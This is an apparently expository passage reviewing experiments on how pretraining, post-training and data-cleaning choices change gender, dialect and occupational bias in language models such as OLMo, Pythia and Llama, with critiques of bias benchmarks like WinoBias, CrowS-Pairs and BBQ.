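Developers rebalance a set of photographs by adding, dropping or reweighting whole pictures. Text can be edited more finely, because changing "he" to "she" can turn a sentence about a man into one about a woman and leave the rest unchanged. If a model trained on the edited text behaves differently from an otherwise identical model trained on the original, the pronoun changes caused the difference. Few researchers have run this experiment because it requires repeating part of the pretraining. More often, they compare a corpus with a finished model. *How far can bias go?* (2024), for example, reports that the language model OLMo amplifies the gender bias in its corpus.

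### The WinoBias test

Both main retraining experiments use WinoBias, the set of sentences about pairs of professions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built it from 40 occupations, sorted by the share of women in US labor statistics. In the earlier example, the pronoun refers to a developer who argued with a designer. Women made up 20 percent of developers and 54 percent of designers, so a model that relies on the stereotype will link "he" to the developer, which is correct, and "she" to the designer, which is wrong.

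The division into male and female jobs is crude for jobs split almost evenly between men and women. Editors count as female because 52 percent are women, while salespeople, at 48 percent, count as male. A system passes if its stereotype score is zero, but Zhao and colleagues warn that passing doesn't show that the system is free of bias.

The WinoBias sentences are also difficult by design. The strongest of the three systems tested failed badly on them, yet swapping the genders in ordinary text barely changed its score, from 66.4 to 65.9. A system that relies on a stereotype in hard cases can do without it when the text contains enough other clues.

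The same paper contains an early test of counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of texts with the group words swapped. In the system's training text, more than 80 percent of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male. On sentences that can be resolved only by their meaning, the uncorrected system scored 26.6 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. Replacing people's names with neutral codes cut the gap to 21.3 points, and adding swapped copies as well cut it to 5.9. To reduce it to 1.1, the team also had to replace the system's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings and had been derived from other text. Part of the bias came from these embeddings, so editing the system's own training text could not remove it.

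### The OLMo 2 experiment

That system did one narrow task. Nadkarni and colleagues applied a similar idea to pretraining the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of general language models whose training text is public.

The researchers first ran each model on WinoBias at an early point in its training and kept only the sentence pairs where it got the stereotypical sentence right and the other one wrong. This gave them a list of professions on which the model was biased. They then searched the training text used just before that point for documents mentioning one of these professions. If the profession was mostly male, they changed every masculine pronoun in the document to a feminine one. In a separate experiment, they did the reverse for mostly female professions. They used a grammar program to determine whether "his" should become "her" or "hers".

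Finally, they repeated that part of the training with the edited text: 500 training steps for the smaller model (steps 5,500 to 6,000) and 150 for the larger one (steps 2,000 to 2,150). In each step, the model processes one batch of text and adjusts its parameters. They made three runs of each version and also repeated the training on the unedited text. The edits were small when measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads:

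| Model | Stereotype targeted | Test pairs | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Male professions | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Female professions | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Male professions | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Female professions | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four cases, though Nadkarni and colleagues published the size of the reductions only as a graph. The smaller model started with more bias and had a larger drop. The reductions are good evidence that the pronouns near a profession affect how a model treats that profession. A general tendency to produce the word "she" would not easily explain them, since the test supplies the pronoun and the model chooses the profession.

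The bias did not disappear. One likely reason is that the model had already been trained on unedited text for thousands of steps. Swapping pronouns also leaves other signs of gender in place, such as first names and "Mr.", so a model could still learn from them that developers are usually men.

### How far the OLMo 2 result reaches

The team's choice of test pairs makes the bias look larger than it is across the whole test. In every chosen pair, the model was by definition right about the stereotypical sentence and wrong about the other, a gap of 100 points. Only 173 of the 783 pairs were chosen for the smaller model and 47 for the larger one. Some of these pairs would have come out differently by chance in a second run, so the comparison with reruns on unedited text matters. The last row of the table covers only 18 pairs, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by almost 6 points, and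 the row is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

A model that guesses at random also has almost no gap, so part of the reduction could come from the model getting worse at the stereotypical sentences.

Nadkarni and colleagues targeted their edit at the professions in the test, which was the right choice for finding out whether pronouns have an effect. A developer who wants a fair model also needs to know what happens with occupations outside those 40, such as pilots or plumbers.

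The larger question is whether the effect lasts. The team measured it immediately after the edited stretch, with most of pretraining still to come, and nobody has followed a pronoun edit through the rest of pretraining and post-training. In the CLIP experiments, the data used last had a strong effect on one kind of bias, so later unedited text could plausibly restore the stereotype. Post-training could change it again, as it did in OLMo 3.

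### The earlier Pythia experiment

An older experiment edited the text used at the end of pretraining, so its results apply to finished base models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced a family of models trained on the same public text in the same order. For four of these models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7 percent of training (21 billion tokens) with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21 percent with the same change. They changed pronouns throughout the text, whether or not a document mentioned a profession.

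On WinoBias, models of every size chose the stereotypical answer less often after the edit, and the largest ended up biased against the stereotype. Bias also fell at every size on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other. The drop was clearest in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. The scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues did not determine whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of language understanding, fell only marginally.

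The WinoBias results need careful interpretation because Biderman and colleagues changed the test. They used only the stereotypical sentences and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace the profession. A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias. But each occupation is the correct answer equally often, so a model that always chose "her" would also score about 0.5. Training on text full of feminine pronouns could easily make a model do this. That can't explain the largest model's score, which fell below 0.5, but it may explain some of the improvement in the other models.

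The largest model's result suggests that an audit of a whole corpus can mislead, because text from late in training seems to affect a model more than its share of the corpus would suggest. If 90 percent of the pronouns near "mechanic" are masculine, changing all of those in the last 7 percent of the training text to feminine ones lowers the masculine share across the whole text only to about 84 percent. An auditor would still report a heavily male profession and expect the model to follow the stereotype.

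The two experiments show opposite patterns for model size. In Pythia the larger models tended to change more, while in OLMo 2 the smaller one did. The smaller OLMo 2 model also trained on edited text for more than three times as many steps, at a different stage of training, so comparing the two OLMo 2 models can't isolate the effect of size.

### Testing corrections on very small models

Neither experiment corrected a whole corpus from the start, which would be closer to what a data duty requires. The main obstacle is the amount of computing needed to train a model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, propose doing this research on BabyLMs, models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Training one took them about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older language model that fills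 in missing words.

The researchers first checked whether a BabyLM reacts to debiasing as BERT does. They applied six methods to both models after pretraining and compared the changes in bias and performance, which had a correlation of 0.981. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they used canonical correlation, which weights bias and performance to make the two models agree as closely as possible and tends to be high with so few methods. For a second BabyLM, trained for much longer, the correlation was 0.796. The check also covered only methods that developers apply to an existing model, so it doesn't directly show that the two models respond alike to changes in the pretraining text.

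Trhlik and colleagues then changed the training text and trained the BabyLM from scratch each time. Their bias score is the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test:

| Change to the training text | Bias | Language performance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then close to the original |
| Duplicate as many random sentences | Slightly lower | Same loss as with swapped copies |
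| Delete toxic and hateful sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller drop than with toxic ones | Slightly worse |
| Have a language model rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Swap references to gender and race at random | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly better |

Adding swapped copies made the corpus 59 percent larger, which might itself affect the model. In control runs, duplicating random sentences lowered performance as much as swapping did but had little effect on bias, so most of the change in bias came from the swapping itself. The researchers repeated the run with swapped copies from four random starting points and got similar results.

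Trhlik and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to larger models. They recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which researchers then have to confirm on full-size models. An earlier study found much the same as the last row of the table with RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, which gives that result some support. But BERT and its relatives are not built like chatbots, and Trhlik and colleagues say that models of this kind cannot replace large language models in such research. BabyLMs' language skills are also too limited for more demanding tests of bias in actual tasks, so the scores measure which sentences a model rates as likely, not how it would treat anyone.

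### A targeted edit and a general cleaning

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the model's outputs before changing its training data. From the results, they knew which professions to look for, so they could leave about nine tenths of the documents unchanged. A developer who starts with the dataset, as a fairness rule for training data suggests, doesn't have that list of professions. The obvious approach is to count groups and concepts across the dataset and correct whatever looks skewed, including skews that have no effect on the model.

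The two approaches also target different proportions of pronouns. A data duty would probably lead a developer toward balance, with "he" and "she" about equally common near "developer". In the OLMo 2 experiment, the edited documents about male professions had no masculine pronouns left. An auditor measuring association bias in those documents would have found a stronger skew than before, in the opposite direction. That skew reduced the model's bias because it offset what the model had already learned. Balanced text in the same stretch of training would have been a weaker correction, and neither the OLMo 2 nor the Pythia experiment tried it.

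Swapping also makes some text false. In an edited biography, a male engineer becomes "she" while keeping his name. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by removing names. That is acceptable for a program that only resolves pronouns, but it would keep a general model from learning about specific people. Article 10 of the AI Act requires data to be as free of errors as possible, so a provider that swapped pronouns on a large scale would correct one defect but introduce another. Adding swapped copies alongside the originals keeps the accurate text in the corpus but still adds false text.

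Gender is also the easiest case in English, because a short list of words has ready counterparts. Religion and ethnicity have no pronouns to swap, and changing a word like "mosque" to "church" changes what the text is about. For race, Trhlik and colleagues used a second language model to rewrite the sentences, and that model can introduce its own biases. They suspect this happened when they had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences. Rewriting those sentences lowered bias much less than deleting them did.

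## OLMo: gender bias traced from the corpus to the finished chatbot

The pronoun-swapping experiments cover only the base model. To trace bias into the finished chatbot, an auditor needs the post-training data and the intermediate versions of the model, which few companies publish. Both are public for OLMo, so an auditor can count references to men and women in each dataset, predict how the next version of the model will behave, and run that version to check the prediction.

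The researchers traced gender bias through OLMo's post-training without retraining the model on altered data. They could therefore show which stage changed the model, but not which feature of the data caused the change.

### The first OLMo

*How far can bias go?*, first posted in 2024, covers the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The team listed 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 documents for each from Dolma, the model's three-trillion-token corpus. They then counted words for men and women in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women. Homemaker had the highest share of words for women, at 84.8 percent.

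An audit that reports gender balance only by sector can miss skews in individual occupations. The team also scored whole sectors by their distance from an even split, where 0 is even and 0.5 means only one gender. Cleaning jobs scored 0.02, which looks balanced. But that sector has just four occupations, and one of them, homemaker, scored 0.35 on its own, so the sector score must come from pooled counts in which opposite skews cancel out.

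The team next had three versions of the model write about each occupation. These were the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the finished chatbot, called Instruct, which had also gone through preference optimization. With 23 prompts, four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, they collected over 3 million texts. They discarded any text that contained words for both genders or for neither, and calculated

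amplification = average over occupations of (women's share of the model's texts − women's share in the corpus)

Unlike the formula that Seshadri and colleagues used for images, this one has a direction. A positive result means that women appear more often than in the corpus. For a mostly male occupation, that reduces the skew until women pass 50 percent and then creates a new one. A negative result for such an occupation is bias amplification in the ordinary sense. The results, in percentage points, were:

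| | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Average distance from an even split (corpus: 25) | 35 | 21 | 25 |

An audit of the corpus would have predicted the base model's behavior fairly well. Women's share in the corpus correlated strongly with their share in the model's texts, whatever the prompt or sampling setting, though the model underrepresented women somewhat more than the corpus did. After post-training, the correlation fell to moderate or low, and Instruct wrote about women more often than men in many occupations that the corpus associates with men. Women's share rose much less in construction than in engineering, so part of the stereotype remained.

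An audit of the post-training data could probably have predicted the change in the SFT version's overall average. The published distances imply that women's average share in the corpus was between 25 and 34 percent, which puts the SFT version at roughly 40 percent. In the supervised data, 39 percent of the gendered words near occupations were female.

The same audit broken down by sector would have been misleading. Installation and repair leaned slightly female in the supervised data, at 52 percent, but after training on it, the model wrote about women in those jobs 3.4 percentage points less often than the corpus does. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most male sector in the supervised data, at 72 percent, but the trained model wrote about women in those jobs 18.5 points more often than the corpus does.

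The accepted and rejected answers in the preference data both lean male, by 12.8 and 20.4 percent on average, but training on them may have pushed the model toward women. An auditor who counted men and women would expect the opposite. Preference optimization makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and here the rejected answers were more male. The team suggests this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, an auditor can learn very little from counting people in a preference dataset, and needs to measure how the gender balance differs between the accepted and rejected answers.

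Some of the jump from base to SFT may come from a change of task. The base model can only continue a text, so the team gave it unfinished sentences, while they asked the later versions to describe a suitable candidate or write a personal profile. SFT and Instruct received the same prompts, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them, and women's share still rose by 16.6 points.

### OLMo 3

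Gadhia and colleagues, who found more female characters after every post-training step of the newer OLMo 3, collected 19,200 stories about 15 occupations, half of them with the person's gender stated in the prompt. The prompts for the base model and the later versions were almost the same this time, apart from the opening words that a base model needs. In the stories that left gender open, the odds of a female character rose as follows:

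| Version | Odds compared with the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After preference optimization | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The intervals overlap a great deal, so the evidence for the first rise is much stronger than for the two smaller ones after it.

Multiplying the odds by 3.14 changes the share of women much more in some occupations than in others, depending on the starting share. If the base model makes half of its gardeners women, the finished model makes 76 percent of them women. If the base model makes 2 percent of its carpenters women, the finished model makes 6 percent of them women. Gadhia and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Across all versions, the odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times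 as high for a carpenter as for an artist. After post-training, the model produced more women overall, but male-dominated jobs were still the least likely to go to a woman.

The odds of a character being a woman more than doubled, contrary to two simple predictions an auditor could have made from the supervised data. The data had a 7.7 percent surplus of words for women, and a model that copied it would make 51.9 percent of its characters women, so the auditor would expect no large change in either direction. The mentions of the occupations mostly leaned male, so the auditor would expect more men.

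A different audit might still have predicted the test result. Both counts cover every kind of text in the dataset, whereas the test asked for stories about invented workers. In the image studies, captions that resembled the prompts predicted the pictures better than captions in general did, and nobody has made the equivalent count for OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues also audited only the supervised data, not the corpus or the preference pairs. But the kind of audit that a developer would most naturally run to satisfy a data duty did not predict the test result.

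Counting characters also misses changes in how a model writes about them. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. Every stage of post-training made the stories about men considerably more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and statistically indistinguishable from zero after the later stages. The finished model wrote about women more often when the prompt left the gender open, but its stories about them were now less varied than its stories about men.

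### Equal shares, the workforce or the corpus

Whether post-training made OLMo fairer depends on the baseline. Suppose women are 20 percent of the engineers in a corpus and 35 percent of those in the workforce. A base model makes 15 percent of its engineers women, and the chatbot built from it makes 65 percent of them women:

| Baseline | Base model (15%) | Chatbot (65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (50%) | 35 points too few | 15 points too many |
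| Labor statistics (35%) | 20 points too few | 30 points too many |
| Corpus (20%) | 5 points too few | 45 points too many |

Against equal shares, post-training more than halved the disparity. Against either of the other baselines, it made the disparity larger and reversed its direction.

The real figures show the same pattern. Post-training reduced the first OLMo's bias, measured as the average distance from an even split, from 35 points in the base model to 25 in the Instruct version, the same distance as the corpus. But it also more than tripled the model's distance from the corpus, from 8.5 points to 27.1.

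The first OLMo's base model wrote about women less often than their share of the American workforce would suggest, so when later training added women, the model at first moved closer to that share. OLMo 3's base model already exceeded women's share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, so every later stage took it further away. Both models come from the same institute, but their training data differed, and so did the prompts. The OLMo 3 prompt told the model to fill in missing details and gave gender as an example. How a base model compares with the workforce may therefore depend partly on the prompt.

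These baselines serve different purposes. As with the image generators, only a comparison with the corpus shows whether a model adds to the skew in its data. A comparison with labor statistics shows whether the stories accurately reflect who does which job in one country and one year. This comparison is rough, since Gadhia and colleagues had to match "entrepreneur" with a leftover category of managers. They use the statistics as a reference, not a target. Using equal shares as a baseline reflects a view about how a model should choose a character's gender when the user gives no information about it.

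An average can also hide the stereotype completely. If a model made every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man, women's average share across the two jobs would be 50%, the same as the equal baseline. The average distance from an even split would be 50 points, the maximum.

### A change that came with one recipe

Studies of a single model family can't show whether the models' bias changed because of post-training in general or because of one developer's methods. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, separated these explanations for a different bias. They asked models whether political claims on social media were true, and varied the job in the poster's profile to test whether a model judged the same claim false more often when it came from, say, a line cook than from an accountant. The claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the right answers were known.

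They compared base and finished models from six families. Two of the finished models, Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B, started from the same Meta base model. Meta's post-training left the effect of the poster's job almost unchanged. Tülu-3, an open recipe whose data the Allen Institute also used for OLMo 2, increased doubt about the lower-status posters by a little under one percentage point. OLMo 2 changed by a similar amount, from slight leniency toward these posters to slight suspicion. Someone auditing the shared corpus would have made the same forecast for both 70-billion-parameter models and been wrong about one of them.

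In OLMo 2 the reversal appeared during supervised fine-tuning, so AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations used for that stage. Lower-status jobs appeared in 0.4 percent of users' messages and professional jobs in 3.1 percent. The conversations contained 57 claims attributed to someone with a named lower-status job. No part of the dataset consistently paired such jobs with doubtful replies. The researchers conclude that the cause is probably spread thinly across the data, and that finding it would require repeating the fine-tuning with and without the suspected examples. This result is awkward for data duties because the developer had released everything and a direct search still found nothing to correct.

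The effect is small and depends on the measure. Post-training introduced a slight suspicion of lower-status posters in the probabilities OLMo 2 assigned to "true" and "false", but in the model's final verdicts it mainly removed the earlier leniency, leaving the two groups about even. Seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showed no extra suspicion of lower-status posters.

AlDahoul and Zaki also describe errors that misled them earlier in the project and could affect any comparison between a base model and a chatbot. Post-training makes models better at telling true claims from false ones, so researchers may scale up the base model's bias to match before subtracting it. For one smaller model, that adjustment made a tiny change look large. AlDahoul and Zaki recommend reporting the unscaled difference first.

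A model's reactions to irrelevant details also shift during training. An emoji for the poster's favorite color came to affect the verdict about as much as the poster's job did. A researcher who doesn't measure this drift can easily mistake it for a change in bias. The studies of gender bias in OLMo have no similar control, though drift is unlikely to explain a doubling of the odds.

Finally, a test can stop working and still produce numbers that look like measurements of bias. AlDahoul and Zaki tried 11 models and sizes, and five failed basic checks but still produced such numbers. Some of the five could barely separate true claims from false ones, and one had almost stopped using the words "true" and "false" after post-training.

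### Dialect prejudice after human feedback

Companies often try to make a model less offensive in post-training by having people rate its answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found an early sign that this might remove only the bias that raters can easily see. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English ("they be feelin too real") and one in standard American English ("they feel too real"), and asked what kind of person would say each, without mentioning race.

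Hofmann and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback, to see what that training had changed. They rated the adjectives that each model linked most strongly to African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt only used the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They argue that the web text used for pretraining contains both open and hidden prejudice, and that filtering and human feedback target only the open kind. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

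The contrast between open and hidden prejudice has since become less clear. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer post-trained models rate matching tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models still rated the African American English versions less favorably, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, as a tool that ranks applicants might. When the prompt named the dialect, the bias was usually about as large, and often larger. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar result for word associations. Naming a dialect produced a stronger bias than using it in 70 percent of the cases where the two effects differed significantly. These findings may conflict with the earlier result partly because Hofmann and colleagues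 named a racial group, while the later studies named a way of speaking.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided that problem by doing the post-training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods that learn from human preferences, then repeated one method with Mistral as the base model and with other datasets, including OLMo's preference data. The links between traits and racial groups named in the prompt changed noticeably, but the links between traits and dialect kept much the same overall pattern in every version. Supervised fine-tuning before the preference training made the biases harder to shift, so the order of the stages can matter as well as their data.

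Preference training may fail to correct dialect bias partly because its signal is inconsistent. Some methods use a reward model, a separate program that learns from preference data and scores the chatbot's answers. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers, with the questions in either standard English or African American English. On average, the models scored the standard English version higher for problems about algorithms and the African American English version higher for planning problems. The differences were small, and Yang trained no chatbots with these scores. Still, scores that favor different dialects on different topics are unlikely to remove a consistent prejudice against one dialect.

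Barnhart and colleagues added more of the missing dialect to the data, as a representativeness rule would suggest. They had GPT-3.5 translate a preference dataset into African American English, then trained one model on the translation and another on an even mix. The model trained on the full translation linked traits in general somewhat more strongly to the dialect than the model trained on the mix did, but the pattern of which traits were linked to which dialect persisted. The translation added examples of the dialect but nothing to counter these associations.

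## A debiasing pipeline built to meet the AI Act

Görge and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, built a pipeline with the AI Act's data duties in mind. This series of programs balances how often groups appear in a text dataset and removes stereotypes about them. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on the cleaned text and measured the models' bias. A provider that cleans its data before adapting a model would follow much the same steps, so this is one of the most direct tests of whether such cleaning changes the model.

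### The four components

The dataset, Small Heap, contains 50 million tokens of English news, Wikipedia articles and other web text. The pipeline starts from a list of words for each group. To make the lists, the team asked GPT-4.1 fifteen times for 300 words per group, dropped words that never occur in a reference text, and had one person check the most promising ones. The checker removed ambiguous words, such as "parent" for an age group, and words that only suggest a group, such as "European" for Christians. This left 142 pairs of words for women and men, but only 19 words for middle-aged people, including "middle", which usually has nothing to do with age.

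The next component counts these words and calculates representation bias, which measures how far the groups' shares are from equal. Small Heap has 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women, so women's share is 28 percent and the bias is 0.216. Scores for different attributes are not directly comparable, because the maximum for M groups is 1 − 1/M, which is 0.5 for two genders and 0.8 for five religions.

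A small language model marks sentences that may contain stereotypes, and a larger one answers questions about their wording, such as whether a sentence describes a whole group or one person, and a lasting trait or a single act. The questions build on an earlier paper by Görge and two colleagues, *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025). A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above about 0.63. It deletes a claim that men are only interested in sex (0.86), but also "he's a muslim somali immigrant" (0.72), which describes one person. Deleting that sentence makes mentions of Muslims slightly rarer in the data. The filter classified 79.9 percent of 134 sentences from Small Heap correctly. Only 31 of them contained a stereotype, so a program that never flagged anything would have been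 right about 77 percent of the time.

The last component is counterfactual data augmentation. In this pipeline, it only swaps words for the more common group with words for a less common one, and the new sentence replaces the original. A simple version swaps words in a random half of the eligible sentences. A checked version skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical keyword, and makes only as many swaps as are needed to balance the groups. A language model usually chooses the new word, then checks whether the sentence is still grammatical and factually correct.

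One sentence in the dataset begins "a billionaire tech investor says he has enough backing" and describes a ballot measure to split California into six states. The pipeline finds "he" on its list and counts one word for men. The filter keeps the sentence because it makes no claim about men in general. The sentence has no year and none of the political keywords, which include "election" and "vote" but not "ballot". The pipeline changes "he" to "she", and the checking model accepts the result. The new sentence reads well but is false, because the investor was a man. The checking model has instructions to reject a pregnant man, but it cannot determine the sex of an unnamed investor.

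### Results on the data

One person then judged 100 of each version's decisions, counting a decision as correct if the swap worked or if the pipeline was right to leave the sentence alone:

| Attribute and version | Sentences changed | Representation bias | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, simple | 38% | 0.216 → 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, checked | 16% | 0.216 → 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, simple | 34% | 0.355 → 0.054 | 23% |
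| Age, checked | 2% | 0.355 → 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, simple | 30% | 0.409 → 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, checked | 6% | 0.409 → 0.378 | 46% |

The checked version works reasonably well for gender. For age and religion, the team could achieve balance or accuracy, but not both. Writers seldom mention someone's religion or age unless it matters to the subject, so natural-sounding swaps are hard to find. The simple version changed a Lutheran credit union into a "satsangi" one, and the checked version changed it into a Jewish one. The instructions for choosing words also recommend changing a Buddhist monk into a Jewish one.

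The score also doesn't show that the simple version reversed the skew. That version changed words for men into words for women in about 190,000 sentences. Even at one word per sentence, that is enough to put words for women in the majority, so the remaining 0.121 must be a skew toward women of about 62 to 38. The checked version made far fewer swaps and almost certainly left words for men in the majority, by about 58 to 42.

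### Results on the models

Görge and colleagues tested only the gender versions on models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on 18.7 million tokens of text. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

As a control, which many earlier studies lacked, Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of uncleaned text. These are the results for the largest model, with the ideal value for each bias test in brackets:

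| Test | Original model | Uncleaned text | Cleaned, simple swaps | Cleaned, checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (0) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to Reddit sentences about women and to matching sentences about men. HONEST counts hurtful completions, and HellaSwag measures common-sense reasoning.

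Cleaning seems to help on every bias test when the results are compared with the original model. When they are compared with the model trained on uncleaned text, cleaning helps slightly on HONEST and makes the other three scores worse. The smaller models gave mixed results too. Across three models, two cleaned versions and four bias tests, 17 of the 24 scores are closer to the ideal than the original model's score, but only 8 are closer than the score after fine-tuning on uncleaned text. None of the six RedditBias scores is among those 8.

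Some of these differences may be noise, since the team reports one result per version. All the CrowS-Pairs scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests a test of 320 pairs, so the gap between 0.603 and 0.631 is nine pairs.

The team's own test gave a clearer result. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a", 100 times for each of ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male jobs. Converted from bias scores into women's share of the gendered completions, the results are:

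| Model and jobs | Original model | Uncleaned text | Cleaned, simple swaps | Cleaned, checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, female jobs | 78% | 85% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.6B, male jobs | 36% | 29% | 85% | 65% |
| 1B, female jobs | 73% | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| 1B, male jobs | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| 8B, female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| 8B, male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

Cleaning brought the male jobs close to an even split in the two Llama models, but made the female jobs more female in all three models. Görge and colleagues call this over-correction. The link between gender and job also weakened. With checked swaps, the gap between female and male jobs shrank in all three models. In the largest, it was 27 percentage points, compared with 40 after training on uncleaned text.

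A single score for all 20 jobs would miss this. In the largest model, that score would go from roughly 10 points too few women to 11 too many, which looks like no improvement. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) describes the same problem in reward models, where an overall bias score can hide opposite tendencies.

The data would also have been a poor predictor of the overall gender balance in a model's output. The checked dataset still contained more words for men than for women, but the output of the largest model trained on it featured women more often than men.

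### Why the gains were inconsistent

Görge and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning set may have been too small to override what the models had learned from far more text. It was large enough to change their behavior, since the same amount of text, once cleaned, raised women's share of the male jobs from 20 to 47 percent in the largest model. But the team did not test other amounts, so more cleaned text might still have done better.

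Alternatively, the models may have already learned the stereotypes in pretraining, and deleting some 13,000 stereotyped sentences from a later dataset gives them no examples that contradict those stereotypes. The remaining gap between female and male jobs fits this explanation, but it also fits a dataset that is too small. Telling these explanations apart would require training a model from scratch on cleaned text, as in the BabyLM experiments, where adding swapped sentences did lower bias scores.

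The one-sided swaps are the best-supported explanation for the over-correction. Replacing men with women everywhere should raise women's share in every job, including nursing, and it did in all three models. The simple version, which made more swaps, had the larger effect. A comparison dataset also supports this explanation. Another team had rewritten Small Heap with gender-neutral words and "they" in place of "he" and "she". Training on that version moved both female and male jobs toward an even split in both Llama models, though only by 3 to 6 points. A direct test would keep the originals and add swaps in both directions, but Görge and colleagues avoided this because it doubles the data. They also always combined swapping with the stereotype filter, so their results can't show what the filter contributed.

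The remaining explanation is that the standard benchmarks measure bias badly.

### What the stereotype benchmarks measure

For CrowS-Pairs, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one, a discovery is "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other version has "male". The score is

share of pairs in which the model finds the more stereotypical sentence more likely

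and the ideal is 0.5. StereoSet keeps the group and changes the description, as in "My mother is very overbearing" and "accomplished", or asks which of two sentences better follows a given one. Görge and colleagues used StereoSet only to test their filter, which identified 93 percent of its simple sentences correctly.

In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The answer isn't in the text, so the correct response is that nobody can tell, and "John" is the stereotyped response. Other BBQ questions include the answer in the text, to test whether the model still follows a stereotype. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) points out that BBQ is the only one of these three benchmarks with "Unknown" as a possible correct answer.

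*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) sampled about 100 tests from each of several benchmarks and estimated that only 3 percent of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs were free of flaws. For StereoSet, the figure was 6 percent for pairs that differ within a sentence and zero for pairs of follow-on sentences. It was higher for WinoBias, the test used in the pronoun-swapping experiments, at 22 to 38 percent. Some flaws are only typing errors, but ignoring those raises the CrowS-Pairs figure only to 7 percent.

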